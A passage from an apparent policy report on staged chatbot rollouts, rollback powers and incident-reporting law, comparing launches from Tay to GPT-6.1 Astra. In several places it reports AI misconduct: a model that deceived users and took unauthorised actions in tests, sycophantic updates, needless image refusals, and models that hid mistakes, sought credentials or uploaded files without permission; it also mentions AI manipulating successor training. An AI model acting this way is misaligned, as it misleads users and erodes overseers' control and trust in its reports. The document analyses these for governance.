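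The company's own researchers found the fault before any public cohort had the model. The second problem is striking because OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier as much better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks. An improvement in one version evidently doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in the next, so a developer has to repeat the tests even for a small version change.

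Releasing the model to a small cohort would have been the wrong response here. When a developer already knows that a new model misleads users more often than the old one, giving it to 1% of users exposes them to a known fault and teaches the developer little.

OpenAI faced the same rivals in late September as at the start of the month, so competition alone can't explain why it widened access to one model in a day and a half and cancelled another. The evidence about the two models differed. Tests of GPT-6.1 gave a clear warning, and deception was one of the problems OpenAI had promised, after the GPT-4o episode, to treat as a possible reason to block a launch. In April 2025, the only warning had been that GPT-4o "felt" off.

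Cancelling GPT-6.1 may also have been easier than it looks. OpenAI already had a newly launched flagship with more demand than it could serve, and another safety failure so soon after the Hugging Face breach would have been very damaging. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a rival's model had been clearly ahead. The company did not publish GPT-6.1's scores or the standard it failed to meet.

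### The launches compared

The table adds Bing Chat and the GPT-4o update to the six cases above.

| Launch | What was staged | What failed | Who noticed | Time to correction | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | User studies, then all of Twitter | Racist and antisemitic posts | Twitter users | 16 hours | Facebook was about to open Messenger to chatbots |
| Galactica, 2022 | Nothing | Invented facts and references | Scientists | Three days, for the demonstration only | OpenAI was two weeks from launching ChatGPT |
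| Bing Chat, 2023 | Access by waitlist | Hostile replies, often in long chats | Testers and journalists | Ten days, to the first turn limit | Google had just announced Bard |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Languages and countries | False historical pictures, needless refusals | Users | Three weeks to a pause, six months to a return | OpenAI already offered images in ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A/B test, then everyone within two days | Flattery | Some staff beforehand, then users | Five days | Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month earlier |
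| Grok, July 2025 | Nothing, as far as xAI's account shows | Antisemitic posts | Users of X | 16 hours | OpenAI was preparing GPT-5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Staff, then security customers for a day, then paying tiers | Order of access and computing capacity | Subscribers | About a day for access; new $200 subscriptions paused after a week | Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests only | Deception and unauthorised actions | OpenAI's researchers | Before release | As for GPT-6 Astra |

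In all six launches where the chatbot itself misbehaved in public, outsiders complained before the company corrected the problem. This is partly a selection effect, since faults that a company finds first seldom become news. Still, it means each company's monitoring was too slow, or too easy to ignore, on at least one important occasion.

Tay and Grok were corrected fastest, perhaps because they posted in public, where thousands of people could see the same offensive message within minutes. ChatGPT's flattery appeared in private conversations, where each user saw only a small part of the problem and might well have enjoyed it. Developers can't count on public outrage to alert them to problems in private conversations.

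The corrections are not strictly comparable either. Microsoft shut Tay down but only shortened Bing's conversations, and Meta's correction left Galactica's weights in circulation.

### How strong is the evidence of pressure?

Accounts from people who did the testing are better evidence that competition shortened a test than a close launch date, which doesn't prove it. Most of these accounts concern OpenAI.

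In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week. One employee told the newspaper that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The model was released in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to be first, and that an analysis completed after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. If that is accurate, the rush meant that OpenAI got the result too late for it to affect the launch decision.

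The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had been giving testers less time with its models before release. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

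That reply has some merit. The number of days is a crude measure of testing, because a computer can run 54,218 tasks far faster than people could. But automated tests mostly check for faults that somebody has already described, and a week is very little time for outside experts to get to know a model and invent new attacks.

Some employees have spoken under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025, 12 former employees told a court that OpenAI's planned corporate restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. Both statements warrant caution because they come from people who had fallen out with the company's leadership or opposed its plans, but they are consistent with the testers' accounts.

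Google faced similar criticism. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that employees who tried Bard before its launch had called it a "pathological liar" and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found the chatbot was not ready. Google said that responsible AI remained a priority.

The pace of releases also puts pressure on staged rollouts. According to the list in 9to5Mac, OpenAI launched six numbered versions between GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 on 3 September 2026, an average of one new version every eight weeks. It sped up the release of GPT-5.2, the "code red" model of December 2025, in response to Google's Gemini. With eight weeks between versions, two weeks of staging would take up a quarter of a model's time as the company's newest, and a three-month study of users would finish after the next version had arrived.

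Even so, on the day Astra launched, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Investors read such comments, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected public share offerings.

Companies can also have financial reasons to be cautious. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 4% of its market value in one day in February 2024 as the dispute over Gemini's pictures continued. Staff can press for caution too. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its August pause. But these pressures work best against obvious, embarrassing faults. A version that made users slightly more dependent on it would probably raise revenue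 before anyone proved it harmful.

### What the companies reply

OpenAI's main answer is that delaying a release also harms people. In June 2026, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports. Altman told employees that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

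Delay is a serious concern for defenders, because attackers keep working while a company runs its tests. But it is a better argument for choosing the first cohort well than for releasing to everyone at once. OpenAI gave security organisations access to Astra first, so a longer stage would mainly have delayed everyone else.

Ordinary users also lose something by waiting, but usually not much. A subscriber who waited two weeks for Astra would still have had GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model until then. Even a full refund for those two weeks would cost less than $100 per person on the $200 plan. OpenAI's offer of usage resets suggests a cheaper way to make waiting acceptable, though it would have worked better if the company had announced it with the launch. Subscribers complained about an order of access they hadn't expected, which OpenAI could have explained beforehand.

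Developers also argue that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, but weakened that commitment in February 2026. Axios reports that Anthropic argues in its revised policy that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

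This argument is about whether to develop dangerous models at all, and it is a much weaker reason to hurry a rollout. If a company limits a new chatbot to 1% of its users for ten days, its rivals gain little lasting advantage. Launching the flattering version of GPT-4o or Gemini's image generator faster would not have made any competitor behave more responsibly.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in August 2026 about how much delay was necessary. OpenAI paused some work, while Anthropic maintained in a report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether a developer gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable standard. Freedman doubted that outsiders could count on developers to do so, because that would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify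 a model's alignment from inside the company. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 the following month is the best evidence so far that a developer will sometimes take the time, although it is only one decision, made by the company that stood to profit from the launch.

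## Who can order a pause, and who has to be told?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive decides, alone or with one other officer, whether to release a model or hold it back. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to restrict or recall a model, and California requires companies to report the most serious incidents. But the companies' rules and the laws focus on catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Most of them don't cover an update that makes a chatbot flatter users or encourage users to depend on it.

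### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles its most dangerous models. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. The board has to hear of a problem early to use that power in time, because a rollout can be fast. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o rollout in two days.

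The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and leaves persuasion to other policies. It applies to small updates only if a model's abilities jump unexpectedly. OpenAI published this version on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The framework did not require the advisory group to review a change in personality.

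OpenAI's framework mentions gradual release to wider groups only as one possible safeguard against malicious users, and it lists rollback among the security controls for changes to OpenAI's systems. It doesn't specify how large each release group should be, how long to wait before widening a release, or how quickly users must be returned to an earlier version. In the same revision, OpenAI gave lower priority to safety drills, in which staff rehearse an emergency, and chose to rely on continuous red teaming.

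OpenAI's firmest commitment is to halt development of models with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6 Astra became a test of this rule in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rewrite of the framework itself. OpenAI also decided which safeguards would be enough and whether Astra had them, and it reached that decision 25 days after it first slowed the model's development.

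OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It sets a lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation, meaning strategic efforts to distort people's behaviour, such as election interference. A chatbot that flatters everyone by accident doesn't fit that description. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory".

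OpenAI's incident response plan could cover such a chatbot, because it applies to many kinds of safety incident. Warnings can come from automatic monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Employees then rate the severity, contain the harm, look for the root cause and check whether the law requires a report. OpenAI gives no deadline for containing an incident.

OpenAI has set times for two other tasks. It has a mechanism that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). ChatGPT has no comparable figure, and the GPT-4o rollback there took about a day. OpenAI also promised in September to disclose incidents of model misbehaviour within six business days if they need no further investigation, and within 12 if they need a minor one. Complex cases can take longer.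 Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The first six disclosures concerned models that hid mistakes, looked for credentials or uploaded files without permission, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would treat a change in personality the same way.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

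At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them both to approve a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that competitors already impose, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

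GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, observes that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable even if it decides to proceed. The reports do not by themselves force a pause.

Under its policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a model in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. The policy doesn't set stages for releasing a chatbot or rollback times, and it leaves harms short of catastrophe to other policies.

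Google DeepMind's rules are harder to assess because they no longer name who decides. The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the third version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The second version also said the company "will" update its safety arguments after launch, while the third says it "may" if monitoring makes this necessary. Outsiders can't tell from the third version who could order a pause or what evidence would lead to one.

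### How twelve companies compare

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found for each criterion would score only 51%.

On governance, which includes decision rights, audits and oversight, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 11%. Companies did best at describing how they decide to launch, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did worse on policies for halting development when safeguards fall short, where four companies scored 50% and none scored higher. One of the four, xAI, said only that it "may" shut a system down. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share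 of successful jailbreaks.

Meta's framework mentions staged release as one example of a possible measure but prescribes no fixed set, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills, which would test whether staff can carry out a shutdown. A company that wants a better framework could therefore copy much of it from other companies.

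The scores measure what companies have promised, and a company may do more or less than that. The scores are also becoming outdated. Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, before the company removed its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. They also found that no company promised outside evaluators the freedom to publish their findings, but Anthropic now says that external reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

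### What counts as an incident in European law

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, including mental health.

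The law requires developers to report only the gravest harms, so a fault that affects many more people can go unreported. If an update as sycophantic as GPT-4o's endorses a user's delusions and the user goes to hospital, the developer has 15 days to report once it has reason to think its model was involved, or ten days if the user dies. If the update only flatters hundreds of millions of people and nudges some of them into bad decisions, the developer probably has nothing to report.

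The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators did not search conversations for psychological distress, so they could easily have missed a reportable case. The code partly addresses this by asking signatories to look for incidents in sources such as press reports and social media. Even a report filed on time might arrive too late to affect the rollout, since OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within five days. Such a report would be more useful for revealing faults that remain after a rollback, such as the milder sycophancy in the restored version.

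Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the closest thing in current law to an outside power to order a rollback. It suits a harm that persists for months but is too slow to stop a bad update over a weekend, because the Commission needs time to gather evidence and may first discuss remedies with the developer.

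### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, notes that they must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

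The definition is narrow. An incident qualifies if stolen model weights or a loss of control over the model leads to death or injury, if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property in a single incident, through specified routes such as weapons of mass destruction or an autonomous cyberattack. Those routes don't include flattering users, and lying to users doesn't count as deceiving the developer. A harmful personality update would therefore almost certainly not qualify, even if it contributed to several deaths.

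New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

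| Law | What it covers | Deadline or duty | Would a harmful personality update count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | Report within two to 15 days | Only if the developer connects it to a serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, loss of control, deception of the developer | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
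| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California's law | Report within 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Catastrophic risks from large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Probably not |

How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on what auditors are allowed to judge. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures, so a company with weak procedures could pass such an audit.

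SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their rollback commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that promised to complete any rollback within 24 hours would therefore take a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by requiring every framework to state a rollback time, while letting each company choose the figure.

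Users may never learn about an incident. California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries each year. That protects security details, but a business that relies on a chatbot can't use these reports to find out what went wrong.

### Australia's rollback standard

Australia's government has given its own agencies much more specific instructions on how to run a rollout. In its technical standard for AI in government, the Digital Transformation Agency says agencies should plan both the rollout and the rollback of an AI service. They should shift traffic gradually from the old version to the new one and check that a service is healthy before sending users to it. If a critical failure defined in advance occurs, the service should return automatically to the last stable version. For other failures, a person should analyse the problem and decide what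 to do.

This guidance is more specific about rollback than OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework, and it covers ordinary failures as well as catastrophes. But it says only what agencies "should" do, and it doesn't bind their suppliers. An agency that uses a hosted chatbot can return to an earlier model only if the supplier still offers it. The health checks are also designed for software. To catch a benefits chatbot that had begun to agree with every claimant, the agency would have to define that as a critical failure and find a way to measure it.

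### Should an outside body be able to halt a release?

In June 2026, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (Anthropic, 2026).

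Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, a developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

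The waiting period is like the soak time of a software release, but it applies to a company's own use of its model. Anthropic worries that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained, and a wait would give researchers time to find such a fault first. The wait could be burdensome, because OpenAI has released a numbered version about every eight weeks and 90 days is longer than the typical gap between versions. However, the rule would apply only to large jumps in ability.

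David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that they can afford and their challengers can't, and that they will help to write. Anthropic's thresholds weaken the first part of this charge because they would spare small firms, and a waiting period would slow the leading companies most. The concern about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss. Much of the expertise in testing frontier models is inside the companies that build them, so a new regulator would rely on their advice and recruit their staff. Public funding for independent testers would reduce that dependence.

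There is also a good case for leaving decisions to the companies. They can see their own telemetry and reverse an update within a day, whereas an official would first have to ask for the data. Fixed rules can become outdated, too. Anthropic stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need because it found such lists too rigid, and it praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. A company can stop a release without an order, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 for every user showed that government intervention can be clumsy.

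Leaving a pause to the developer's discretion puts the decision in the hands of people who gain from the launch and choose their own advisers. It also doesn't solve the problem of competition. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and that third-party oversight of all frontier developers is probably the best way to put them into practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before frontier training continues. The argument that companies can manage without rules is much weaker when the companies that would have to follow them say they are needed.

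The company should decide on everyday changes, such as a prompt patch or the rollback of a flattering update, because waiting for permission would prolong the harm. An outside body is better placed to block a release that could do irreversible damage, and to step in when a company leaves a known fault in service. The American proposals concentrate on irreversible damage. None of Anthropic's four categories of catastrophic risk (biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development) would have covered the milder sycophancy that remained in GPT-4o for 100 days after the rollback. A recall power like the one Bernstein proposes for companion bots could cover that sycophancy if lawmakers extended the power to general chatbots.
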